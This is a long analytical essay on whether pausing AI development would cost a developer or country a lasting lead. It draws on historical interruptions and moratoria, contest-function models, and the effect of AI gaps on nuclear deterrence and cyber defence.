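By 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before the war, but the dependent fields had not regained their relative output by 1930. The boycott had ended only four years earlier, so the loss may not have been permanent. Citations to the other camp had not fully recovered either. Relative to citations to work from home, their share was 25 percentage points below its pre-war level during the boycott and still 19 points below it in the years that followed.

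### The right to use a leader's technology

While American biochemists were losing access to German research, the US government used the Trading with the Enemy Act to license German-owned patents to American chemical companies without the owners' consent. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, analysed nearly 130,000 chemical inventions and estimated that the licences raised American invention by 20 per cent.

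This test of the imitation channel suggests that imitation can do more than let a follower copy what already exists. American companies could read the German patents before the war, because patents are public, but the licences let them make the products, which gave them practical experience as well as sales. The benefit came slowly, as Iaria and colleagues date the increase in American patents to the 1930s, more than ten years after the war.

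In Gan's model, diffusion does not improve the follower's own research. If using the leader's technology does improve that research, the follower will catch up with a paused leader sooner than the model predicts. But if the improvement took ten years, as it did in chemistry, it would make little difference during a pause of a year or two.

### A follower without its strongest competitor

During the Napoleonic Wars (1803–1815), Britain led the world in mechanised cotton spinning. The wars protected some parts of the French Empire from British competition much more than others, for reasons that had nothing to do with their cotton industries. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) found that the better-protected regions built more mechanised spinning capacity.

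Regions that had built more capacity because of the protection still did more mechanised spinning long after the wars. Juhász (2014), in an earlier version of the paper, also reports that firms in these regions were more productive 30 years later. As late as 1850, France and Belgium had larger cotton spinning industries than Continental countries that the wars had not protected from British trade.

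The wider economic benefit ended sooner. Regions with more spinning capacity produced more industrial value per person only until the second half of the nineteenth century.

These comparisons are all between followers, so they do not show that France caught up with Britain. They also do not separate market position from know-how, because the protected firms gained both customers and experience. Know-how probably contributed, since more customers alone would not explain why the firms were still more productive decades later.

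Juhász is cautious about applying the result today. In an article by the American Economic Association, she points out that companies can now move technology and people between countries much more easily, so lagging countries may reach the frontier faster. She also says that arguments for this kind of protection "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier".

### What lasted

In these cases, whether the people affected could replace what they had lost mattered more than the length of the interruption, which explains little of the difference between them. The limits on stem cell funding lasted more than seven years, but most of their effect on American output had faded before they ended. Universities replaced federal grants with private money and rebuilt their laboratories, but they could not easily replace their best scientists.

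Losing star scientists can also make it harder for a university to hire good replacements. Iaria and colleagues cite evidence, including some of Waldinger's, that star scientists attract other good scientists to their universities.

Access to knowledge falls somewhere in between. Ending the boycott restored the flow of journals within about a year, but output and citations of the other side's work did not return to their earlier levels. In the growth models, a pause leaves a lasting gap if it slows a follower's learning, and losing either people or contacts could do that.

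The evidence for market position is the weakest, because it comes only from the cotton industry and does not separate the effect of market position from that of know-how.

### What a pause would have to disrupt

Whether an AI pause would have similar effects depends on what it takes away besides time.

| Case | What a pause would have to do to resemble it | What the case suggests would follow |
|---|---|---|
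| Limits on stem cell funding | Remove one source of money but leave others open | Slower progress for several years, then recovery |
| Dismissed scientists | Drive researchers away for good, especially the best | Lastingly slower progress |
| Bombed university buildings | Put data centres out of use until the developer could replace them | A temporary loss |
| Wartime isolation | Stop researchers from learning what rivals discover | Slower progress that outlasts the isolation |
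| Licensed German patents | Let the follower use the leader's technology | Faster research by the follower, after a long delay |
| Napoleonic blockade | Keep the leader's products out of the follower's market | A stronger follower even after the leader returns |

A short pause would do less damage than any of the interruptions in the table if the developer kept its staff, chips and customers. The developer would probably lose little more than the time spent paused. The pause would do more harm if the developer's best researchers resigned, and they are the people rivals would try hardest to hire.

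The blockade is relevant to a leader that pauses only if the leader also withdraws from the market. A leader that stops improving its models can still sell the ones it has, so at first the follower gains no protection from competition. Once the follower has better models, it starts to win the leader's customers, along with the revenue and experience they bring. The cotton industry suggests that the follower might keep some of this advantage after the leader resumes.

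Wartime isolation is closer to what American restrictions aim to do to Chinese developers. If AI research resembles the science of that period, losing access to the very best models would slow a follower more than losing access to merely good ones.

### Where the comparison fails

AI progresses much faster than any of these fields did. American stem cell research took about six years to return to normal. At METR's estimated rate, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete would double almost 17 times in six years, so a developer that took that long to recover would be behind for the whole period that matters. AI developers would probably recover sooner. But part of the delay in stem cell research came from raising money and setting up laboratories separate from federally funded ones, and that kind of work does not necessarily go faster when the technology does.

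AI also differs from these cases in having only a few leading companies. These studies average effects over many scientists, universities or firms, so good and bad luck largely cancel out. In AI, a single breakthrough or the departure of one team could outweigh the average effect of a pause. American stem cell researchers could also turn to partners in the many countries that allowed the work, while a paused AI developer could hardly expect its main rival to collaborate with it.

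Secrecy makes recovery harder still. Scientists published their discoveries, and even in 1917 they eventually received the enemy's journals. Leading AI companies keep many of their methods secret, so a developer returning from a pause would have to rediscover those methods, copy them from released models, or hire people who knew them. Hiring and keeping researchers therefore matters more than it would in a field where everyone publishes.

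However, AI is doing a growing share of AI research. A developer that lost researchers during a pause might be able to replace some of their work with computing power, which none of the universities in these studies could do. Losing people would then matter less than it did in German science, and a chip shortage would matter more.

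## What happened to earlier technology followers and moratoria

Contests between two great powers or two chip makers are too rare to study the way researchers have studied interrupted science, so the evidence comes from individual histories. The cases include rivals that agreed to stop, followers that chased a leader, and a leader that stalled. All are well documented, which biases the selection toward followers that caught up and leaders that fell, because historians write less about countries that gave up. A single history can show that an outcome is possible and how it came about, but not how often it happens.

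### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three hurried to finish their tests, and the last Soviet one took place on 3 November. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the long negotiations that followed in Geneva, which failed mainly over inspections. The moratorium had no inspectors, and in July 1961 the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing, a group of scientists advising President Kennedy, could not tell whether the Soviet Union had tested secretly underground.

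The panel also predicted how the gap would change. If neither side tested, the United States would stay somewhat ahead for a while. If only the Soviet Union tested, in secret, it could take the lead in as little as three to four years. If both resumed, they would probably reach about the same level fairly soon.

The Soviet Union and the United States both resumed nuclear testing within two months. Moscow announced its decision on 30 August 1961, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* says the US government knew of the announcement in advance through intelligence channels. The Soviet Union then conducted 45 tests in 65 days. *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), a US intelligence estimate from the first week of the tests, dates the decision to late July but says that preparations at the test sites had gone on for many months.

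The United States was not ready to resume testing. It answered the first Soviet test with an underground test two weeks later, but larger weapons had to be tested in the atmosphere, and it did not begin those tests until late April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet test. In the foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), the weapons scientist John Foster writes that the country had dismantled most of its testing infrastructure and found the return "technically agonizing". In a speech printed in the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy said his government had looked into keeping laboratories on standby and found it impossible, because top scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never happen.

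Kennedy also compared how many warheads of one megaton or more each side had tested. Before the moratorium, the United States had tested 20 and the Soviet Union 16. The Soviet tests of autumn 1961 raised the Soviet total to 30. Kennedy did not think this had given the Soviet Union superiority, but he feared that another Soviet series without an American reply might.

*DCI Briefing to Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1963), a transcript of a CIA briefing, contains estimates of how much explosive yield each side could get from a pound of warhead, so the gap can be measured before and after. The table gives these estimates in kilotons per pound, with both gaps calculated from the American side.

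| Warhead weight | US and USSR before the new tests | US and USSR after 1962 | Ratio gap, before and after | Absolute gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 lb | 2.0 and 0.4 | 2.0 and 0.65 | 5.0, then 3.1 | 1.6, then 1.35 |
| 2,000 lb | 1.0 and 0.9 | 2.5 and 1.3 | 1.1, then 1.9 | 0.1, then 1.2 |
| 4,000 lb | 1.5 and 1.0 | 2.5 and 1.9 | 1.5, then 1.3 | 0.5, then 0.6 |
| 6,000 lb | 1.5 and 1.2 | 2.0 and 2.3 | 1.25, then 0.87 | 0.3, then −0.3 |

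The American lead in yield grew for weapons weighing 2,000 pounds, shrank for those weighing 600 pounds and became a deficit at 6,000 pounds. At 4,000 pounds, the ratio of American to Soviet yield fell, although the absolute difference grew. The CIA estimated the error in the Soviet yields at 20 to 30 per cent, so the changes at 4,000 and 6,000 pounds may not be real, but the change at 2,000 pounds is too large for that error to explain.

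The lag in time varied just as much. At 2,000 pounds, Soviet warheads after 1962 were more powerful than American ones from before the moratorium, so the United States must have passed the Soviet level after it resumed testing in September 1961. The Soviet Union was therefore less than 16 months behind, even though American warheads of that weight were by then almost twice as powerful. At 600 pounds, American designs from before the moratorium were already more powerful than the later Soviet ones, so the lag was more than four years.

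The Soviet Union had improved the very large warheads it wanted, and the United States had improved light ones for missiles such as Minuteman. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe, the Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group (1962), was impressed by the Soviet tests but concluded that the Soviet Union would need more tests to match American light warheads. The prediction that both countries would reach a similar level came true for yields of 2 to 10 megatons. The CIA expected the remaining gaps to close too, because both countries would eventually reach the same physical limits.

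Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) argue in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* that weapons designers lose their judgement after three to five years without tests, and cite the moratorium as proof. They worked at Livermore, a weapons laboratory that opposed limits on testing. According to the CIA's figures, American designers raised the yield of a 2,000-pound warhead two and a half times within 16 months of resuming tests, which suggests that they lost little skill during the 34-month pause.

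Weapons designers may have had a backlog of ideas during the nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961. *Hydronuclear experiments* reports that scientists at Los Alamos used very small nuclear experiments during the moratorium to find safety faults in existing weapons, but could not make some of the repairs until full testing resumed. The United States and the Soviet Union also kept producing weapons and, by the usual estimates, roughly tripled their stockpiles between 1958 and 1961. The absolute gap in numbers therefore grew by thousands of weapons, while the quality of the designs hardly changed.

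The Soviet Union broke a mutual pause in nuclear testing after preparing in secret and gained up to eight months on the United States, but two years later it had no general lead. The United States could respond within months, and nuclear weapons were not improving fast enough for those months to be decisive. At AI's rate of growth, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete would double nearly twice in eight months.

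### The battleship holiday, 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan to a 5:5:3 ratio. It capped new battleships at 35,000 tons and, with a few exceptions, banned building them for ten years. The London treaty of 1930 extended the ban to the end of 1936.

The Washington Naval Treaty was better for Japan, the follower, than it looked. It allowed the United States 1.67 times Japan's tonnage, a gap of 210,000 tons, and fixed both the ratio and the gap. Without the treaty, the gap would probably have grown, because the United States had a far larger economy. To comply, the United States cancelled eleven capital ships it was already building and converted two more into aircraft carriers.

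The navies put their effort into whatever the treaty still allowed. They rebuilt old battleships with better engines and armour, designed cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit, and developed carriers and naval aircraft. Italy and Japan built cruisers heavier than they admitted. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and in 1937 it secretly began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

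The treaty limited carriers in the same 5:3 proportion, but the United States was slow to build up to its limits and Japan expanded its fleet after leaving the treaty. By December 1941 Japan had ten carriers and the United States had eight, counting one small escort carrier. American shipyards then built more than a hundred by 1945, most of them small. The treaty had restricted ships but not shipyards, steel mills or aircraft factories, so once both sides were building freely, the larger American industrial base gave the United States the lead. Compute could similarly determine who leads after a mutual pause in AI.

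It is harder to say whether battleships improved abruptly after the holiday. New American battleships could reach about 28 knots, up from 21 for those built before it, but Britain's *Hood*, a battlecruiser completed in 1920, had already reached 31. Figures for total naval tonnage don't settle the question either, because they mix warships with support vessels and are sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. In any case, navies grew in the late 1930s mainly because governments expected a war.

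### Do technologies jump back to trend?

If inputs keep improving during a pause, a technology should advance unusually fast afterwards, an effect called overhang. Heninger looked for examples in a survey for AI Impacts, *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, and found no good ones.

The survey covered several hundred graphs of technological progress from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries, most of them on costs and production. To count, a technology had to follow a clear trend, stop for an outside reason such as a war or a law, and then return to the trend through rapid growth that came from better inputs. Heninger also considered technologies that a government had banned and later fully allowed.

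The land speed record came closest to returning to its old trend after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but progress stopped again slightly short of the old trend. Few people spent much money on the record, so developers of a more valuable technology might have used the new engines sooner.

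Other candidates failed one of the tests. Growth in the capacity of optical cables paused and then caught up fully, but it paused for a technical reason, as the next generation needed three separate advances at once. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, but Heninger found no usable data on production costs.

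Heninger offers several explanations. Temporary bans tend to last, or to leave stricter rules behind. Scientists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and guidelines replaced the halt a year later. Those guidelines have since loosened, but research is still more restricted than it was before the halt. Investors and skilled people also leave a field when a government stops it, and the people return more slowly than the money. Finally, the inputs to a paused technology may not keep improving. Racing cars made up almost none of the demand for jet engines, but AI is one of the largest markets for the chips it uses, so an AI pause could also slow improvements in chips.

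This is weaker evidence against overhang than the number of graphs suggests. Very few of the technologies ever stopped for an outside reason, so most of the graphs can't be used to learn what happens after such a stop. The survey also looked for a full return to trend, whereas a paused lab in Gan's model recovers only part of its delay. The land speed record is at least consistent with such a partial recovery.

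The argument that bans tend to last fits domestic regulation better than agreements between rivals. The test moratorium and the battleship holiday both ended completely once one party withdrew. By Burr and Montford's count, the nuclear powers set off more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, compared with 231 in the atmosphere in the six years from 1953 to 1958. Work resumed at full speed, although nobody can say whether the weapons reached the level they would have reached without the pause.

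### The Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks later, even though the United States had never stopped its own weapons program.

Espionage shortened that lag. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. But the project still had to wait for plutonium, because the country had to find uranium, build reactors and separate the plutonium without help from spies. Its first production reactor started in June 1948, only 14 months before the first bomb test. By then, Soviet physicists had worked out a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951, after the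 copy had worked.

The Soviet Union relied much more on its own research for the hydrogen bomb than for the atomic bomb. British police arrested Fuchs in early 1950, a year before American scientists found the two-stage design that made very large explosions practical. The United States tested that design in November 1952. Soviet physicists arrived at the same idea in 1954 and tested it in November 1955. Historians still argue about how much the Soviet physicists learned from American tests, but the lag was three years, a year shorter than for the atomic bomb, with much less help from spies. Knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible may have helped them considerably.

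The Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, but it was further behind in producing them. In 1950 the United States had about 300 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 5. By 1960 the totals were roughly 18,600 and 1,600. The American stockpile fell from about 60 times the size of the Soviet one to about 12 times, while the absolute gap grew more than fiftyfold. The Soviet stockpile in 1960 was about the size of the American one in 1954, a lag of six years.

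### Soviet computers copied from IBM

In the mid-1960s Soviet engineers designed capable computers of their own. The best, the BESM-6, performed about a million operations a second, compared with about three million for the fastest American machine. But many Soviet models were incompatible with each other, and there was too little software. At the end of the decade the government decided to build a single family of computers modelled on IBM's System/360, which would let Soviet users run the many programs written for it.

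IBM delivered the first System/360 machines in 1965, and the Soviet versions appeared around 1972. By then IBM had moved on to System/370, whose Soviet equivalents came out in the late 1970s. The lag was about seven years both times.

This resembles the pure delay that Nelson and Phelps thought unrealistic. A follower that copies finished products can start only when the leader releases them, and it takes about as long to copy each generation as it took to copy the last. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years and the follower stays seven years behind, the leader's chips will always have about 11 times as many transistors as the follower's, and the absolute gap will keep growing.

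Copying IBM also took engineers away from Soviet designs, which slowed the progress that did not depend on IBM. Critics blame the decision to copy for the poor state of Soviet computing in the 1980s. They may be right, but Soviet factories also made unreliable chips and disk drives, and original designs would have had to use them too.

### Intel's delayed process

For decades chip makers roughly doubled transistor density every two years, and Intel led. It began selling chips made with its 14-nanometre process in 2014. (Process names no longer correspond to real lengths.) The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC did not surpass the density of those chips until 2017, so Intel was about two and a half years ahead.

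Intel planned to introduce its next manufacturing process, 10-nanometre, in 2016. It tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in one step, and too many of the chips came out faulty. Volume production did not start until 2019. TSMC had begun making chips of similar density in spring 2018.

This result fits a fixed delay fairly well. A developer that loses three years from a two-and-a-half-year lead should end up six months behind, and Intel ended up about a year behind. If nothing else had changed, Intel would have stayed about that far behind.

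Intel's next process was also late. Intel had promised it for 2021 and delivered it at the end of 2023. Its density fell between those of two TSMC processes, one from 2020 and one from late 2022, so Intel was between one and more than three years behind, depending on which is the fairer comparison. In late 2025 the two companies brought their newest processes into production within months of each other, although TSMC's was denser. Intel had taken more than six years to make up much of the lost time.

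Intel's market position did not recover along with its technology. Apple, Nvidia and AMD had come to depend on TSMC, AMD had used chips made by TSMC to win customers from Intel, and Intel itself was paying TSMC to make some of its products. These customers gave TSMC money and experience it could use to develop later processes, much as a protected market had helped the cotton mills under Napoleon's blockade.

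Intel, however, never paused. Its engineers kept working on the 10-nanometre process, and the problems that delayed it may also have delayed its successor. A developer that voluntarily paused with a working technology would not have that handicap, but it might still lose its customers.

### Is imitation getting harder?

Gerschenkron's idea that latecomers benefit from their backwardness is common in international relations too. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli argue that it no longer holds for advanced weapons. Germany quickly built battleships to rival Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but China has struggled to match American fighter jets despite globalisation and cyber espionage. They attribute the difference to an exponential rise in the complexity of weapons, which has made imitation so difficult that it no longer saves time or money.

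Small faults matter in modern weapons. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) points out that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. It found China behind in jet engines and aerospace software. Much of the necessary skill is also tacit, meaning people acquire it by practice and cannot fully explain it. A War on the Rocks article by the same writers quotes former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

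In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue nearly the opposite, that new weapons have always spread rapidly to countries with the means to build them, and that AI will spread even faster through papers, hiring, distillation and theft. They argue that a leader that speeds up speeds up its followers too. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it kept its methods secret, but the release showed everyone else that the approach worked.

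The table compares how long followers took.

| Technology | Leader | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship in service | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909 | 3 years |
| Atomic bomb test | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb test | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 3 years |
| System/360 computers | IBM, 1965 | Soviet Union, about 1972 | 7 years |
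| Fifth-generation fighter in service | United States, 2005 | China, 2017 | 11 years |
| Reasoning model | OpenAI, September 2024 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | 4 months |

The lags down to the fighter jets fit Gilli and Gilli's argument, but six hand-picked cases cannot establish a trend. Followers also did not all try equally hard. The Soviet Union, for example, gave the atomic bomb priority over almost everything else. The true lag in fighters may be longer than 11 years, because a follower's jet could enter service without matching the leader's in performance.

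Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last, which is consistent with the last row. Their counterexamples are stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for making the most advanced chips, where factories, capital and manufacturing skill have kept leaders ahead for decades. The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both hold that knowledge people can write down spreads easily and industrial skill does not, and the Soviet atomic bomb project is an example of both.

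An AI model belongs mostly to the first category. Once it is trained, everything it can do is contained in a file of numbers, so a thief who copies the file has a perfect copy of the model. China, by contrast, never got a working jet engine just by stealing a blueprint. But the thief would still need chips to run the model, and the skill and computing power to train a better one. Without those, a follower would be like the Soviet computer industry, which could reproduce each generation of IBM computers but not get ahead of it.

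A follower that imitates quickly can still be far behind if the technology is improving fast. Battleship designs improved so slowly that a four-year lag in them could matter less than a four-month lag in AI.

### A bomb or a chip?

Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" because AI has no finish line. They expect countries to keep accumulating capabilities, as chip makers keep shrinking transistors. They argue that even self-improving AI would not give a lasting lead unless its growth was exponential, because rivals would catch up once their own AI began improving itself. That condition is less demanding than they imply, because AI software efficiency has already been growing roughly exponentially. With exponential growth, whether rivals catch up depends on how much they learn from the leader.

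When Amodei warns about authoritarian states building AI first, he treats AI more like the bomb than like chip making, with a threshold that transforms the position of whoever crosses it. If AI is like chip making, a leader that pauses for longer than its lead can expect to fall behind by roughly the difference, and may lose customers for much longer, as Intel did. If AI is like the bomb, the same pause matters only if the rival crosses the threshold in the meantime, in which case the rival alone has the capability until the other side crosses it too.

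Real technologies combine thresholds with continual improvement. A country either has an atomic bomb or does not, but within a few years of its first test the Soviet Union was competing with the United States over the yield, weight and number of weapons, a competition with no end point. AI is likely to improve continually and pass many thresholds on the way, such as the ability to find serious flaws in most software or to do AI research without people.

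The value of reaching a threshold first depends on what the leader does before anyone else reaches it. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, much longer than any measured lead in AI, but it did not use that advantage to stop the Soviet Union from building one.

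## Which kind of gap matters for attack and defence

Knowing that a pause left one country six months behind its rival and half as capable would not be enough to predict who would win a conflict between them. We would also need to know how capability affects the outcome. Economists model this with contest functions, which give each side's chance of winning based on what both sides put into the contest. According to Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, economists use them to study contests ranging from sports to armed conflict.

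### When the ratio decides

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a widely used contest function. If two rivals have capabilities A and B, the first wins with probability

A^m / (A^m + B^m)

If two rivals have capabilities A and B, the odds that the first wins are (A/B)^m to 1, so only the ratio of their capabilities matters. The exponent m sets how strongly an advantage affects the odds. A rival with twice the other's capability wins 67 per cent of the time if m is 1, and 80 per cent if m is 2.

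Under steady exponential growth, a developer that paused would therefore face the same odds ten years after resuming as on the day it resumed. Under linear growth its odds would move back towards even, and under faster-than-exponential growth they would get worse.

The value of m matters as much as the length of the pause. If capability doubles every six months, a 12-month pause with m = 1 gives the rival the same 80 per cent chance as a six-month pause with m = 2.

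Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that the combat equations of the British engineer Frederick Lanchester are the extreme case, in which m is infinite. The stronger side then always wins, however small its advantage. Lanchester's equations also define what "stronger" means when one side has better weapons and the other has more of them. Suppose one side has X units of quality a, the other has Y units of quality b, and every unit can fire at any enemy unit. Their numbers then fall as follows:

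dX/dt = −bY

dY/dt = −aX

It follows that aX² − bY² stays constant throughout the battle, so the two sides are evenly matched when aX² = bY². This is Lanchester's square law. A side's strength is proportional to its quality and to the square of its numbers, so having about 1.4 times as many units (the square root of 2) offsets a twofold edge in quality.

A pause in AI development holds back the quality of a country's models but need not reduce the number of copies it can run. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China. If that meant ten times as many copies, then under the square law the extra copies would make up for models a hundred times worse. If model quality doubles every six months, the United States would have to fall 40 months behind to lose its advantage.

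This is too optimistic, because extra copies help only with tasks that the weaker model can do at all. Ten average chess players working together rarely beat a grandmaster. The square law also fails if units fight one at a time, because strength is then quality times numbers. In that case, the same advantage would last 20 months. Researchers who have compared the law with real battles have found mixed support for it.

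### When the absolute gap decides

In Tullock's formula, a side that commits nothing loses everything to any opponent that commits something. Hirshleifer thought this unrealistic, because a country that surrenders usually keeps part of what it had. He proposed a formula that depends on the difference between the two sides:

1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − B)))

Here k plays the same role as m. The next table applies both formulas to two rivals that start at 1 and double every six months, except that one pauses for the first six months. The value of k comes from Hirshleifer, who uses it for illustration.

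| Months since the pause began | Rival that did not pause | Developer that paused | Rival's chance of winning, ratio formula (m = 2) | Rival's chance of winning, difference formula (k = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 52% |
| 24 | 16 | 8 | 80% | 58% |
| 36 | 64 | 32 | 80% | 78% |
| 48 | 256 | 128 | 80% | 99.4% |

The pause hardly matters at first under the difference formula, but it is almost decisive after four years. A smaller k only postpones these results, by one doubling time (six months) for each halving.

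The formulas also give different results for mutual pauses. Suppose one of two equal rivals secretly carries on for a month, which puts it 12 per cent ahead. Its chance of winning rises to 56 per cent under the ratio formula, whatever level both had reached. Under the difference formula, it rises to only 50.2 per cent if the pause began at a capability of 2, but to 78 per cent if it began at 256. The difference formula therefore implies that cheating is more tempting the more advanced the AI is when the pause begins.

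Yet the two formulas are the same if one measures capability differently. Replace A and B in the difference formula with their natural logarithms, and it becomes

A^k / (A^k + B^k)

This is Tullock's formula with k in place of m. The outcome of a contest can depend on both a difference and a ratio, as in chess, where a player's chances depend on the difference in Elo ratings and on the ratio of strengths. The disagreement is therefore about whether capability or its logarithm has the physical effect, and the answer can vary with the kind of conflict.

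Absolute numbers matter in missile defence. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses a simple model in which each interceptor has a fixed chance of stopping the missile it aims at. If that chance is one half and a ship fires two interceptors at each missile, a quarter of the missiles get through on average, which is two out of eight or 20 out of 80. The ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same in both attacks, but a ship that could survive two hits might not survive 20.

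The length of task that AI agents can complete may work the same way. A two-hour agent can work alone for twice as long as a one-hour agent, and a two-month agent for twice as long as a one-month agent. But if a military research project takes an agent six weeks, the two-month agent could do it and the one-month agent could not, while neither of the other two could.

### When a larger gap stops mattering

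Nuclear weapons create a different kind of threshold. A country has a secure second strike if enough of its weapons would survive any attack to devastate the attacker. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that once a country has a secure second strike, further differences in strength hardly affect whether anyone can conquer it. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and thousands fewer warheads, but its weapons make an invasion too dangerous.

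Fearon compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is much weaker. In a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace put the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea over North Korea at a thousandfold. The two allies still have little ability to coerce it.

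US strategy does not fully accept this reasoning. *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* (Acton and Panda, 2026) explains that the strategy rests partly on the idea that a country can win a nuclear war by destroying many of the enemy's weapons before they are launched. The number of weapons then matters a great deal, because planners generally assign two warheads to each missile silo. China had slightly over 200 warheads in 2019 and slightly over 600 in 2024. The present US total of about 3,800 is roughly 18 times China's 2019 total but only about 6 times its 2024 total.

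The United States has lost much of its advantage if nuclear victory is possible, but little has changed if it is not, because China could already destroy American cities. Acton and Panda do not try to settle whether such a victory is possible, since nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for more than 80 years and there is little evidence.

### Could an AI lead make disarming a rival possible?

A gap in AI would matter if it let one side remove the other's ability to retaliate. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that there are three ways to do this: destroy all the rival's weapons, disable the networks through which its leaders give orders, or stop the missiles in flight. Each would have to work almost perfectly.

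A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

Gradual progress could therefore have a sudden effect, because an improvement from 90 to 99 per cent turns an attack with almost no chance of complete success into one with a better than one-in-three chance. A government that wanted to limit the damage to itself would look at the average number of survivors, while one that could not accept losing a single city would look at the chance of complete success in the last column.

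Fearon doubts that any leader could rely on such figures. A disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. The targeted country can also add decoys, move its weapons more often, or find other ways to deliver them. Winter-Levy notes that many of these countermeasures need no advanced technology, so a country that is behind in AI can protect its weapons without catching up. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, which makes them hard to disrupt with AI.

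*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that cost is the main obstacle to missile defence, and that AI could remove that obstacle by the mid-2030s. In the paper's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI let the leading country build interceptors for $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, defence would become cheaper than attack. The leader could then attack first and intercept any of its rival's missiles that survived.

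That example requires a hundredfold fall in cost. Pimpale forecasts a fall of about tenfold, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even a tenfold fall may be too much to expect. Research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, so if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the tenfold fall would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale expects savings there too, because testing and design account for most of the price of some parts.

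The argument also needs a large AI lead. If costs fell in proportion to capability, and capability doubled every six months, a tenfold cost advantage would require a 20-month lead, and a hundredfold advantage a 40-month lead. If two sides were equal and one paused for six months, the other would gain only a twofold advantage. A longer lead could still be dangerous if the weaker side's weapons were already vulnerable. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, judges that China's missile submarines are probably not survivable, which leaves China heavily dependent on mobile missiles.

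How quickly the threatened country adapts may matter more than the size of the lead. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think there could be dangerous periods if AI produces military advantages faster than rivals can respond. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy at times tracked Soviet submarines well because the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but never well enough to disarm it. An AI breakthrough in analysing intelligence could be harder to counter than a new missile shield, because the rival might not notice it. A country that pauses its AI development can keep working on its defences, so a pause need not leave its nuclear forces more exposed.

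Belief in an advantage can be dangerous even if the advantage is not real. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, warns that a country might attack because it fears that its rival will soon be able to disarm it. In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch describe a similar danger from pauses. If a pause let China draw level and its leaders expected the United States to pull ahead again, they might see this as their best chance to act against Taiwan. By this argument, a gap that closes quickly could be more dangerous than one that lasts. But the same fear could drive China to act if the United States did not pause and was about to gain a decisive lead.

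### Time to fix weaknesses

For a hospital or power company, the gap that matters is the calendar time between defenders getting a new capability and attackers getting it. A defender that can repair its weaknesses before attackers find them does not need to be more capable than they are.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can see what the most advanced models will soon let attackers do, and ends when models that let them do it become widely available. Companies can use the time to build the best models into security software, and governments can train the operators of essential services and plan for recovery. Much of this work does not require AI.

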